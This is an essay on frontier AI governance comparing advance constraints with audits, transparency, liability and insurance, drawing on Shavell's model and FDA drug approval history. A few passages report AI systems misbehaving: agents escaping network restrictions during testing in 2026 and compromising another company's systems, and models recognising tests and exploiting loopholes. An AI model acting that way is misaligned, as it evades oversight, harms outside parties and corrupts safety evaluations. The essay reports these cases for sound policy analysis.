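# Can audits and transparency govern AI, or must its development be constrained in advance?

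## What it means to govern a technology before or after the fact

A government can try to limit the harm a technology does by setting conditions that companies must meet before they start, or by letting them start and responding to what happens. Lawyers call the first kind of rule ex ante and the second ex post. The requirement to have a licence to run a nuclear plant is ex ante, while lawsuits for damages and product recalls are ex post. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) observe in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that Western governments have mostly let technology come first and regulation follow, with nuclear technology and human cloning among the few exceptions.

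The dispute over AI is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many of their developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and some governments have begun to require publication by law. Critics argue that disclosure, outside audits and liability all come after the choices that matter. Their opponents respond that rules written before there is evidence will address the wrong risks. The two sides don't always specify what they mean by "before" and "after". Knowing how a company makes a model helps clarify this.

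### The life of a frontier model

A company developing an AI system first decides what to train, then buys or rents computing power, or compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The commitments behind a whole series of models are far larger. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of up to $517 billion for the compute agreements Anthropic entered in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which extend years ahead.

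Rules can already apply at this point. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which companies would first have to notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually might need a regulator's approval to begin, as companies do for a rocket launch. Governments can also impose requirements on companies that sell compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim to make US cloud providers check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks check their customers' identities to prevent money laundering.

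Next the developer collects and filters data, and can remove material such as dangerous technical knowledge, before running pre-training. For weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data until the model has learned a broad base of information. Pre-training is among the most visible stages of AI development because it involves a few large computing customers running very long jobs.

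Further training, or post-training, makes this base model useful, for instance by rewarding it for answers that people prefer or for correct mathematics. It needs less compute than pre-training but more labour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a growing share of recent progress has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them. A rule based only on the size of the pre-training run will therefore miss part of what makes a model capable.

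Developers alternate between post-training and testing, so testing has no single date. Before release, the company and sometimes outsiders look for dangerous capabilities. A check by a government or another outside body is a pre-release review, whether or not the reviewer can forbid the release. Tests are an imperfect guide to how models behave in the world, partly because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Testing can also cause damage. Between May and July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) got past network restrictions during training and testing inside OpenAI and compromised parts of the systems at another company, Hugging Face.

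Companies then use many of their models internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the developing organisation. An internal model may have fewer safeguards than the public version, and it may be able to change the company's code or launch training runs. Most AI rules attach their main duties to release. Kwon and Casper trace this approach to product law, where development ends before use begins and the danger comes from customers' use. Inside a company there may be no clear moment of deployment, because staff try a model out and then come to rely on it. The model's work also feeds into the next model, which is why Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it".

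A company can release a model in two ways, and the choice matters a good deal for any rule that applies afterward. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can still change or withdraw it, but once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall them. Use, monitoring, incident reports and lawsuits follow release. Cloud providers could in principle keep records at this stage too, but they would have to track a very large number of small automated requests instead of a few identifiable customers.

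### When a rule is written, when it acts, and whether it can stop anything

People who want rules "in advance" may want the legislature to write them before there is evidence of harm. They may want rules that apply early in a model's life. Or they may want rules that can stop a company, whereas today's rules mostly produce information about it. A rule can meet one of these demands without meeting the others.

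Scientists traced the smog of Los Angeles to car exhaust in the 1950s, when millions of dirty cars were already on the road. The emission limits that followed were a response to existing harm, but a carmaker now has to meet them before it sells a new model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that rigorous scrutiny of products such as cars, aircraft and food often began only after major disasters. So the fact that a rule acts ex ante tells us little about whether anyone foresaw the harm. Trading halts on stock exchanges are the reverse case, since the exchange sets the trigger in advance but the halt takes effect during trading.

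A rule can also apply early without having the power to stop anything. A duty to notify the government of a training run applies about as early as a rule can but doesn't by itself stop the run, while a recall comes late but can take a product off the market. As Kwon and Casper read the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill from 2025, developers of advanced systems would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but the bill's prohibition covers only systems that leave the developer's custody. A company that kept a powerful model to itself would arguably owe the government information but face no prohibition.

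Rosenbacke and colleagues mainly emphasize the power to stop. They argue that control requires people who can prevent or interrupt an action while that still changes the outcome, and they point out that outside evaluators at AI companies can look and warn but cannot halt anything. That description seems right, but it somewhat understates the value of information. British and American government testers have found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers then fixed them even though no one had a veto. Governing is harder when a developer hears the warning and disagrees with it.

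The table places the main instruments on these three scales. A transparency duty is a legal duty to publish or report information. Approval regulation bars a company from selling a product until an authority has assessed the evidence and approved the sale. An upstream constraint is a binding limit on whether, how or how fast a company develops an AI system, rather than on the system's release or use.

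| Instrument | When someone writes the rule | When in a model's life it acts | Can it stop anything? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency duty | Before or after evidence of harm | Any stage; today mostly at release and after incidents | No, it informs |
| Audit | Before or after; it needs a standard to check against | Any stage | Only if a law or contract makes the next step depend on the result |
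| Liability | The general principle exists early; courts work out the details after harm | After harm, though the prospect of a lawsuit can influence earlier choices | Rarely; it mainly compensates |
| Recall | Usually before the particular defect comes to light | During use | Yes, except for published weights |
| Approval regulation | Often after earlier products did harm | Before release | Yes, the release |
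| Upstream constraint | Before anyone knows what the model in question will do | Before or during training, or before internal deployment | Yes, the development itself |

Audits can govern a technology before or after the fact, though people misclassify them more often than any other tool. An audit is a check, by someone other than the developer's own team, of whether a system or company meets a stated standard. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that "an audit arrives after the training run", which is correct for that run, but the definition doesn't require an audit to happen at any particular time. Suppose one team applies one set of tests to one model. If it does so a year after release and publishes a report, the audit informs the public. If it does so the week before release and the company is free to ignore the result, the audit is a pre-release review without a veto. If the company may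 not release the model until the team is satisfied, the same audit becomes an ex ante rule, close to approval regulation.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each developer commit in advance to a list of checks it must complete before its next consequential step. Under such a rule, an audit that follows one training run also precedes the next. Whether a check is "ex ante" therefore depends on the step in question, since a check done between training and release is ex post for training but ex ante for release.

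An audit cannot supply the standard it applies. Brundage and colleagues, who want auditing throughout development and deployment, say that it complements regulation and that auditors need meaningful safety standards to audit against. Without a standard, even an auditor with a veto has to guess what counts as safe enough, and early in the life of a technology the legislature may be guessing too.

### The Collingridge dilemma

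David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave this difficulty its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could still steer it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

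A technology becomes harder to control as it gets entrenched, with other industries, habits and investments growing up around it. Collingridge found that long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure worsen entrenchment, in cases from nuclear power to the US space shuttle. Frontier AI has all four features. If companies commit to compute years ahead, some of the entrenchment sets in before the model exists, earlier than a simple contrast between young and mature technologies would suggest.

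Collingridge's advice, as Genus and Stirling reconstruct it, was to retain some control over a technology by keeping several options open and preferring decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. The dilemma does not settle the argument over AI for either camp, because early rules are made with little knowledge of the technology's effects and late rules have to change a technology that is already entrenched. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same bind for policymakers as an "evidence dilemma".

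In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson checked this bind against several decades of environmental and safety regulation and found that history refutes the extreme version. Regulators did well when a new product caused harm through a familiar mechanism, as when a new engine emits known pollutants. They also did well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where rare accidents were poorly understood but the risk was concentrated in a limited number of technically competent organisations that could build in several layers of protection. They struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with harms that depend on how people choose to use a technology, and with loosely defined technologies whose single name covers many different activities, a group in which Parson included AI.

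That classification predates today's frontier models and now looks only half right. The use of released models is as diffuse as Parson feared, but training looks more like the favourable cases because it takes place in a few organisations with enormous facilities. This is much of the appeal of upstream constraints, since control is comparatively easy at that stage, even though knowledge is poor. Control may become harder, because developers can cheaply pass on some of a large model's abilities by training a smaller one on its outputs, and newer methods let them spread training across several sites. *Beyond Training* also reports an argument that capable models with published weights have made control through compute providers partly obsolete.

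### The pacing problem

A related difficulty is the pacing problem, in which law falls behind technology. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems are governed by outdated frameworks and others by nothing meaningful.

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) summarises in its introduction one of Marchant's examples, from American air quality law. Congress tied its clean-up requirements to the ozone standard without allowing for changes in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically. Enforcing the requirements unaltered after an update would have been absurd. The law conflicted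 with its own revision procedure even without any new technology. Marchant's remedies include laws that expire unless the legislature renews them, mandatory reviews, and broad principles in place of detailed rules.

*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as, in a sense, the pacing problem restated. The two overlap, but they need different solutions. Passing laws overnight would solve the pacing problem, but a legislature would still not know which law to pass about a technology whose effects nobody had seen. Even if it could foresee those effects perfectly, it could still take years to act. The time between recognising the need for a rule and an authority being able to enforce it is called the regulatory lag, and it can be measured for the European Union's AI Act using known dates.

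### Four questions for each case

Evidence can partly answer whether audits, transparency duties and liability can govern frontier AI, or whether its development has to be constrained in advance. Other fields have tried most of these instruments, and the relevant experience comes from medicines, aircraft, independent audits and genetic engineering. Within frontier AI, the relevant cases are California's transparency law, the EU's AI Act, the 2026 incidents with OpenAI's agents, US government review before release, and the proposals to limit the pace of development.

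The same four questions apply to each:

- When did the rule act? The useful answer names a step, such as a training run or a sale, because a rule can come before one and after another.
- Could it stop anything? A power on paper counts for less than one that somebody has used, so it matters who held it and what happened when they tried.
- Who did the checking? A developer's own staff know the most about its product and have the strongest reasons to approve it. Outsiders may have neither the access nor the expertise, and some of them depend on the developer for their fees.
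- What did it cost? Compliance costs are the easiest to count. Delay, products that never appeared and an advantage for firms already in the market belong on the bill as well, and so does the harm that a weaker or later rule let through.

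## The arguments for acting in advance and for waiting

Much of the argument over AI rules is about what should happen to a system while nobody knows whether it is dangerous. Supporters of acting in advance would hold the system back until its developer has shown that it is safe enough, while supporters of waiting would let it go ahead until someone shows that it does harm.

### The case for acting in advance

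Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, make one of the fuller legal cases for acting in advance. Under the licence they propose, a high-risk AI system is unlawful until its provider has shown that it meets requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. They focus mainly on systems that make decisions about people, such as software that ranks job applicants, but most of their reasoning also applies to frontier models. It relies on four claims: some harms cannot be undone, early choices become fixed, a finding changes nothing unless there is a standard to judge it by and a power to act on it, and the developer should carry the burden of proof.

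Almost everyone accepts that some harms cannot be undone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is among the best-known opponents of precaution in technology policy. Yet in the institute's interview with him, *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he accepts that precaution is better justified when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". People disagree about how many of those conditions a harm has to meet. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone start a pandemic. That harm is irreversible and catastrophic but not highly probable, so it fails Thierer's test, even though the expected harm could exceed that of many smaller harms that are nearly certain. Irreversibility therefore supports advance rules only if we also decide how likely a harm must be, and nobody has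 a reliable estimate of that likelihood for frontier AI. Irreversibility also does little to justify licences for systems whose harms a court can partly repair, such as software that wrongly rejects a job applicant.

The claim that early choices become fixed is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, and Malgieri and Pasquale apply it to users. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned Replika, a companion chatbot, and at the end of March it banned ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think both bans were warranted but report that many users suffered emotional distress. A regulator that waits until people depend on a product may hurt them whether it acts or not.

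The evidence cited for this double bind is fairly thin. The press reports are about Replika, and one concerns users who felt that the chatbot was suddenly rejecting them sexually, a change in product behaviour that could happen without any ban. OpenAI made changes to ChatGPT and restored it in Italy about a month after the ban. In frontier AI, the things that are hard to reverse are mostly published weights and long contracts for compute.

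In support of a power to act, Malgieri and Pasquale argue that disclosure does little for the people it is supposed to protect. A notice that a car contains AI is no use to a buyer once every car contains it, and nobody with a job and a family can check thousands of companies that might hold data about them. Requiring companies to explain individual decisions doesn't solve the problem either, because the specific reasons for a deep learning system's decision may be nearly impossible to give. The EU's Court of Justice warned in 2022 that this opacity might deprive people of an effective remedy in court. Even when a regulator proves a violation, a large company may treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

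An audit finding can change what a developer does even when the auditor has no power to stop the developer. Companies have fixed problems reported by government testers who had no veto. Publication can also matter in court, since a company that has written about a danger will find it harder to deny later that it knew. A finding alone is least effective, and a power to stop the company would matter most, when acting on the finding is expensive, for example when the remedy is to shelve a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

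Malgieri and Pasquale would put the burden of proof on developers partly because developers often have vastly more resources than the authorities that supervise them. This is a good reason to make developers produce the evidence, but regulators would still have to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, as it commonly is with frontier models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Under a presumption of unlawfulness, a regulator would have had to decide whether those safeguards were enough, without an agreed standard for judging them. Malgieri and Pasquale acknowledge that the grounds for denying a licence still need work. This is the hardest part of their proposal, and without it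 licensing could become a formality or a ban.

Like most AI rules, the proposed licence would apply only when a model is released, so a company could still train a powerful model and use it internally without needing approval.

### The case for waiting

Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) describes the choice of default as one between the precautionary principle and its opposite, which Thierer usually calls permissionless innovation. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises the latter position as leaving companies free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. Thierer's main cautionary example is nuclear power, which Thierer says excessive precaution has regulated out of existence. This is an exaggeration, since reactors still generate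 almost a fifth of American electricity. It also seems to conflict with Parson's finding that nuclear power was one of the technologies regulators handled well, but both can be right because Parson was looking at accidents and Thierer at reactors that nobody built.

A common argument for waiting is that regulators don't know enough to write good rules. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of solar power. For over a decade, forecasters predicted that growth would level off, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. Legislators are unlikely to predict AI's progress any better. But developers are often ignorant too. They don't know exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, and sometimes learn about an ability only after release. The regulator's ignorance is a reason to leave a decision to the developer only if the developer knows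 more and has a reason to act on what it knows.

Rules written early may also address the wrong risks. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the instinct to legislate for new technology usually goes further than is justified. If a legislature had enacted Malgieri and Pasquale's proposal in 2023, companies would have had to produce evidence about discrimination and accuracy before selling a system. The law would not have covered the agents that got out of OpenAI's test environments in 2026, because they did so during training and testing. Such a law would still address a real problem, discrimination, but it would do harm if regulators assigned their few experts to it or if politicians believed that they had dealt with AI.

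One objection is that compliance favours large firms, partly because a fixed cost takes a smaller share of their revenue. A cost of $10 million is a tenth of annual revenue for a company that takes in $100 million, and a thousandth for one that takes in $10 billion. Malgieri and Pasquale would apply the requirements first to the largest companies, or to systems that affect more than a million people. They concede that a start-up's software for scoring students may be riskier than a large firm's product, so size is only a rough guide to danger. The objection is weaker for frontier models, because anyone who trains one from scratch already spends far more than the paperwork is likely to cost.

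The evidence on innovation is also less one-sided than opponents of regulation suggest. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (2026) describes findings on the effect of European technology rules as mixed. Research more consistently finds that uncertainty about future rules discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. Waiting can prolong that uncertainty, so a start-up might reasonably prefer a known rule now to an unknown one in two years.

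### Adapting instead of restricting

Another argument for waiting is that society can absorb the harms and recover. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and Narayanan expects this to take decades. They therefore argue that governments should try to reduce uncertainty about the risks and rely on resilience against catastrophes, meaning the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. Finding and fixing software flaws, for example, helps against hackers whether or not they use AI. They warn that drastic interventions, which others justify by the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI, could make things much worse.

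They extended the argument in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, quotes it as saying that extraordinary interventions tend to restrict activity because of anticipated harms, limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal processes of governance. These are real drawbacks, but they don't always occur together. A law that requires approval before release restricts activity because of an anticipated harm, but a legislature can pass it through the normal process. Drug approval works this way, and few people today would call it extraordinary.

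*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that "AI is continuous with earlier technologies" does not follow from "impacts arrive gradually". It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing AI down would also slow the development of defences. A review in the legal journal Jotwell says the argument does not extend to laws about harms that AI systems already cause, such as deepfakes.

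The 2026 essay answers a critic who accepts that the economic data so far look like those of a normal technology, but thinks that AI could quickly become dangerous in many new domains because new abilities emerge unexpectedly. This seems to be the more serious objection. The speed of economic adoption is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophic misuse, because one group with access to a capable model could be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if offices and hospitals adopt AI slowly. Capabilities have also improved very quickly since 2025.

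Resilience also requires investment, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss why governments have so far been reluctant to provide it. If governments neither restrict developers nor pay for defences, they are in practice just waiting. Support for resilience extends well beyond people who think AI is a normal technology. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson's 2026 analysis for the research organisation RAND, treats resilience as a core part of a competitive national strategy even if much more advanced systems arrive. Winter and Bullock take a middle position, in which governments avoid overregulating now but build the capacity to act quickly later.

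### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems are improving rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), its predecessor, mentions two ways of managing this. Under a trigger rule, a developer has to take specific precautions once new evidence of a risk appears, such as tests showing that a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Alternatively, the developer has to provide evidence of safety before releasing the model. A trigger looks like an attractive compromise because the legislature can write it in advance without restricting anyone until there is evidence of a risk.

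But both approaches depend on tests, and the 2026 edition finds that models recognise tests and increasingly exploit loopholes in them. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the trigger is never met and the release goes ahead. A regulator who demands convincing evidence of safety and distrusts the same test will hold back the model even if it is harmless. Better tests would reduce both errors. Until then, choosing an approach means choosing which error to make more often, and the right choice depends on how bad each error is.

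Waiting does not always produce the missing evidence. Some evidence, such as how many people try to misuse a released model, comes only from use. But developers already hold a lot of what governments want to know, and a law can require them to share it. This is one reason transparency duties appeal to people on both sides, including those who want to reduce uncertainty before doing anything else.

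### Shavell's model of liability and regulation

Economists have studied a more general version of this choice since long before modern AI. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide whether lawsuits after an accident or safety rules before it will work better:

- whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for the full harm
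- whether anyone would successfully sue it
- what each system costs to run

In the formal version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. Society is better off if the company takes a precaution whenever it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A company that faces only liability makes a different comparison. It takes the precaution if

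> cost of care < fall in the probability of harm × chance of being held liable × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

The last term is there because a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for the harm it might do "judgment-proof".

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 5% to 1%. It saves society an expected $40 million (4% of $1 billion), so a company should take it. A company that has more than $1 billion in assets and is certain to be held liable would do so. A company with only $200 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected saving is $8 million (4% of $200 million), which is less than the precaution costs, and it skips the precaution. Society loses $30 million in expectation, even though the company knows the risk and has calculated correctly.

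Liability also fails to deter companies with plentiful assets if lawsuits are unlikely to succeed. With a 20% chance of being held liable, the rich company would save only $8 million in expected damages by taking the precaution, so it skips it too. In this example, liability changes the company's decision only if that chance is above 25%.

A regulator can make the opposite error. Suppose it believes the figures above and requires the precaution, but for one company the precaution actually lowers the risk only from 1.5% to 1%. The company must then spend $10 million for an expected benefit of $5 million. Under liability, it would have rightly declined to take the precaution. The waste is larger if the cost makes the company abandon a useful product.

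If the regulator can't tell the two kinds of company apart, the mandate gains $30 million for each dangerous company that would otherwise have skipped the precaution and loses $5 million for each of the others, so it is worth having if more than one company in seven is dangerous. That threshold comes entirely from the invented numbers, but the two camps disagree about a threshold of this kind. Neither can calculate it for frontier AI, because nobody knows the probabilities.

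Shavell's own numerical example shows how the two tools can work together. Companies differ in the harm they would do, from $10,000 to $100,000, and the regulator knows only the spread. It has to set one standard for all of them, and the best one is $86.12 of care, the right amount for the average company. Those that pose less than the average danger spend too much and those that pose more spend too little. Shavell then varies how much the companies own and how likely a lawsuit is:

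| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better tool if used alone | Best standard when liability also applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When liability works reasonably well, the best policy combines it with a standard low enough that most companies exceed it for fear of lawsuits. In the last row, liability is too weak to push any company above the standard, so it adds nothing.

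### What the model implies for frontier AI

For ordinary harms, such as a faulty product that injures its user, frontier AI looks like the top row. The victim knows what happened, and the developer can usually pay and knows more about the product than a regulator does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) considers tort law, which lets people sue over harm done to them, reasonably well suited to such harms. Ball thinks it is much weaker as a way to govern how companies develop frontier models, where proposals would often hold a developer responsible for a customer's misuse of the model and leave judges and juries to decide how careful the developer should have been.

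Catastrophic harms look more like the bottom row. Shavell noted that lawsuits are a weak incentive when harm is hard to trace, appears after a long time or is spread over many victims. A cyberattack carried out with the help of a model whose weights are public could be very hard to trace to that model. The largest developers could pay for a billion-dollar harm, but a company with $200 billion in assets that causes a trillion-dollar harm is in the same position as the small company in the example above. If a harm destroys the courts or kills the people who would sue, there is no liability at all.

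Knowledge is the hardest factor to judge. Shavell extended the model to cases where the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not, and found that regulation does better when companies underestimate the danger. This may apply to weapons, since governments have classified information about them, but developers know far more about their own models. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for approval regulation of frontier AI, adds that the harms are so unpredictable that liability is unlikely to make developers account for them fully. This is a fair objection to liability, but a regulator also has trouble setting a standard for a harm it cannot predict.

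In Shavell's account, liability costs less to run than regulation, because courts get involved only after harm while regulators have to check everyone all the time. Few companies develop frontier models, so this advantage is probably small in their case. Courts also make mistakes, which Shavell's basic model leaves out. In *Litigation and Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) consider errors by both courts and regulators, and ask when complying with regulation should protect a company from lawsuits.

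On balance, the model supports a mandatory minimum for the precautions that matter most in a catastrophe, with liability covering everything else, but it does not specify what the minimum should contain.

### Whether insurance closes the gap

If a developer can't pay for the harm it might cause, an obvious remedy is to make it buy insurance. In the example, the fair premium for full cover of a $1 billion harm would be $50 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. An insurer that can check whether the company has taken the precaution will offer it the lower price, so the company will spend $10 million on the precaution to save $40 million in premiums.

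The company has little reason to buy this cover voluntarily. It has only $200 million in assets, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and it would be paying $50 million mostly to protect other people. A law that required just $200 million of cover wouldn't help, because the precaution would lower the premium by only $8 million. If the insurer can't observe the precaution, the premium is the same with or without it, so full insurance removes even the weak incentive the company had before. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For these reasons, Shavell has analysed both requiring full cover and forbidding liability insurance.

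*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews how insurers have behaved in other industries. Some enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. Others charged too little to win market share, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI safer, in part because developers are racing for market share and their founders tend to be overconfident, but that this is unlikely without government intervention. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a business interest in the answer, though Trout states that the company did not fund the research.

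Trout prefers a narrow law that would require developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine risks. It would encourage the leading developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A developer could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its parent company. In a mutual, each developer pays for the others' accidents and so has a reason to check on them. But the same few developers would also own the insurer that checks them, and they might all prefer it to be lenient.

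Insurers, too, can pay only so much. Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as a precedent. US law has combined compulsory insurance for that industry with a cap on its liability since 1957. An AI insurer with $20 billion would be as unable as its customers to pay for a trillion-dollar harm. Compulsory insurance could do a good deal about smaller accidents, but it would work as a rule imposed in advance. If a developer needed insurance before it could train or release a model, an insurer's refusal would stop it much as a regulator's would.

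## Medicines: proof of safety before sale

People who want AI companies to prove safety in advance often cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before anyone may sell it. Congress created this power in stages, and the two largest followed drug disasters. The history of US drug regulation provides evidence about both kinds of rule, because the government mostly reacted to harm for several decades and has now required approval before sale for more than sixty years.

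### How two disasters produced approval

Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, federal officials could inspect medicines already on sale and remove some of them, but companies did not have to test a new drug for safety. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors had been using successfully against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's taste, appearance and smell, then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

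A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, as Ballentine (1981) writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, a history of the case for the FDA's magazine. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles. The FDA could legally seize them only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have forced its recovery. The search recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons, but the missing six gallons had caused all the deaths.

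A bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years. It passed after the deaths, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and they could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected, so a slow or overworked regulator let drugs through by default. The 30-day window for US government review of new AI models resembles this design.

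The 1938 law faced a major test in September 1960, when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Doctors in about two dozen other countries were already prescribing it, often for morning sickness. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* recounts that the application went to Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the agency a month earlier. Kelsey found the safety data incomplete and repeatedly refused to accept the application despite pressure from the company. In 1961 reports began to link thalidomide to severe birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000 children worldwide.

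The thalidomide case is some of the best evidence for making companies prove safety. Kelsey could block the drug without predicting birth defects, because Merrell had not shown it to be safe. A regulator who had to prove harm first would have had no grounds to block it in 1960.

But the law covered only sales. Companies could still send doctors unapproved drugs to try on patients, and about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide this way, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Some American children were born with the same defects. A rule that applies only at the point of sale can work as intended and still fail to prevent harm during testing.

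Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. As Clarke explains in *50 Years Ago*, an FDA account of the law, the agency now had to explicitly approve a new drug, whereas its silence had previously counted as approval. Companies had to show through well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they had to report harmful side effects promptly. People in trials had to give informed consent.

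The requirement to prove efficacy had little to do with thalidomide, which was unsafe and which the old law had already kept off the market. Senator Kefauver had been calling for stricter drug laws for two years, and the disaster created political support for them. Even so, the requirement addressed a real problem. The 1962 law also made the FDA review the effectiveness of drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938. By 1984 the agency had judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for decades.

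### The process today

A new drug now goes through the steps below. The trial sizes and lengths come from UNC's *Summary of the Clinical Trial Phases*. The times for laboratory work and review are rough figures from Antidote's *From research studies to your pharmacy shelves*, a guide for patients.

| Step | What happens | Typical time | What the FDA can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory work | Researchers look for a promising compound, then test it in cells and animals | 4 to 5 years for discovery, at least 1 year for testing | Very little |
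| Permission to test on people | The company submits its results and trial plans; a separate review board checks that the study protects participants | 30 days for the FDA's review | Put the trial on hold |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people take the drug, mainly to find side effects and a tolerable dose | Several months | Stop the trial |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it, for early evidence that it works | Several months to 2 years | Stop the trial |
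| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients take part in larger studies of benefits and side effects | 1 to 4 years | Stop the trial |
| Review | FDA staff examine the evidence | 6 to 10 months | Refuse approval |
| Monitoring after sale | Companies, doctors and the FDA collect reports of harm, and companies run further studies | As long as the drug is on sale | Require new warnings or studies, or withdraw approval |

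The FDA's control starts years before sale, when a drug could first hurt a person. The 1938 default still applies at that step, so a trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. An AI rule modelled on the whole process would therefore cover any training, testing or internal deployment that could harm outsiders, as well as release.

Companies design, pay for and run most of the trials. The FDA relies on the evidence they produce, but it checks their plans beforehand and analyses the results itself to reach its own decision. This takes a large organisation. The FDA's 2024 budget was $7.2 billion, which covered all its work, including food regulation. Since 1992, company fees have covered part of the cost of drug reviews. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report based on a meeting of experts on medicines and AI, warns that these fees give the industry leverage,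 because the agency must regularly account for its budget to the companies it reviews.

How strict drug approval is depends on the evidence the agency asks for. From the 1960s the FDA generally expected two convincing trials. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial by luck, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior official, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial would normally be enough. They argued that scientific advances make a single high-quality trial more informative, according to BioPharma Dive, which also noted that many drugs had already reached the market on one trial since Congress changed the law in 1997.

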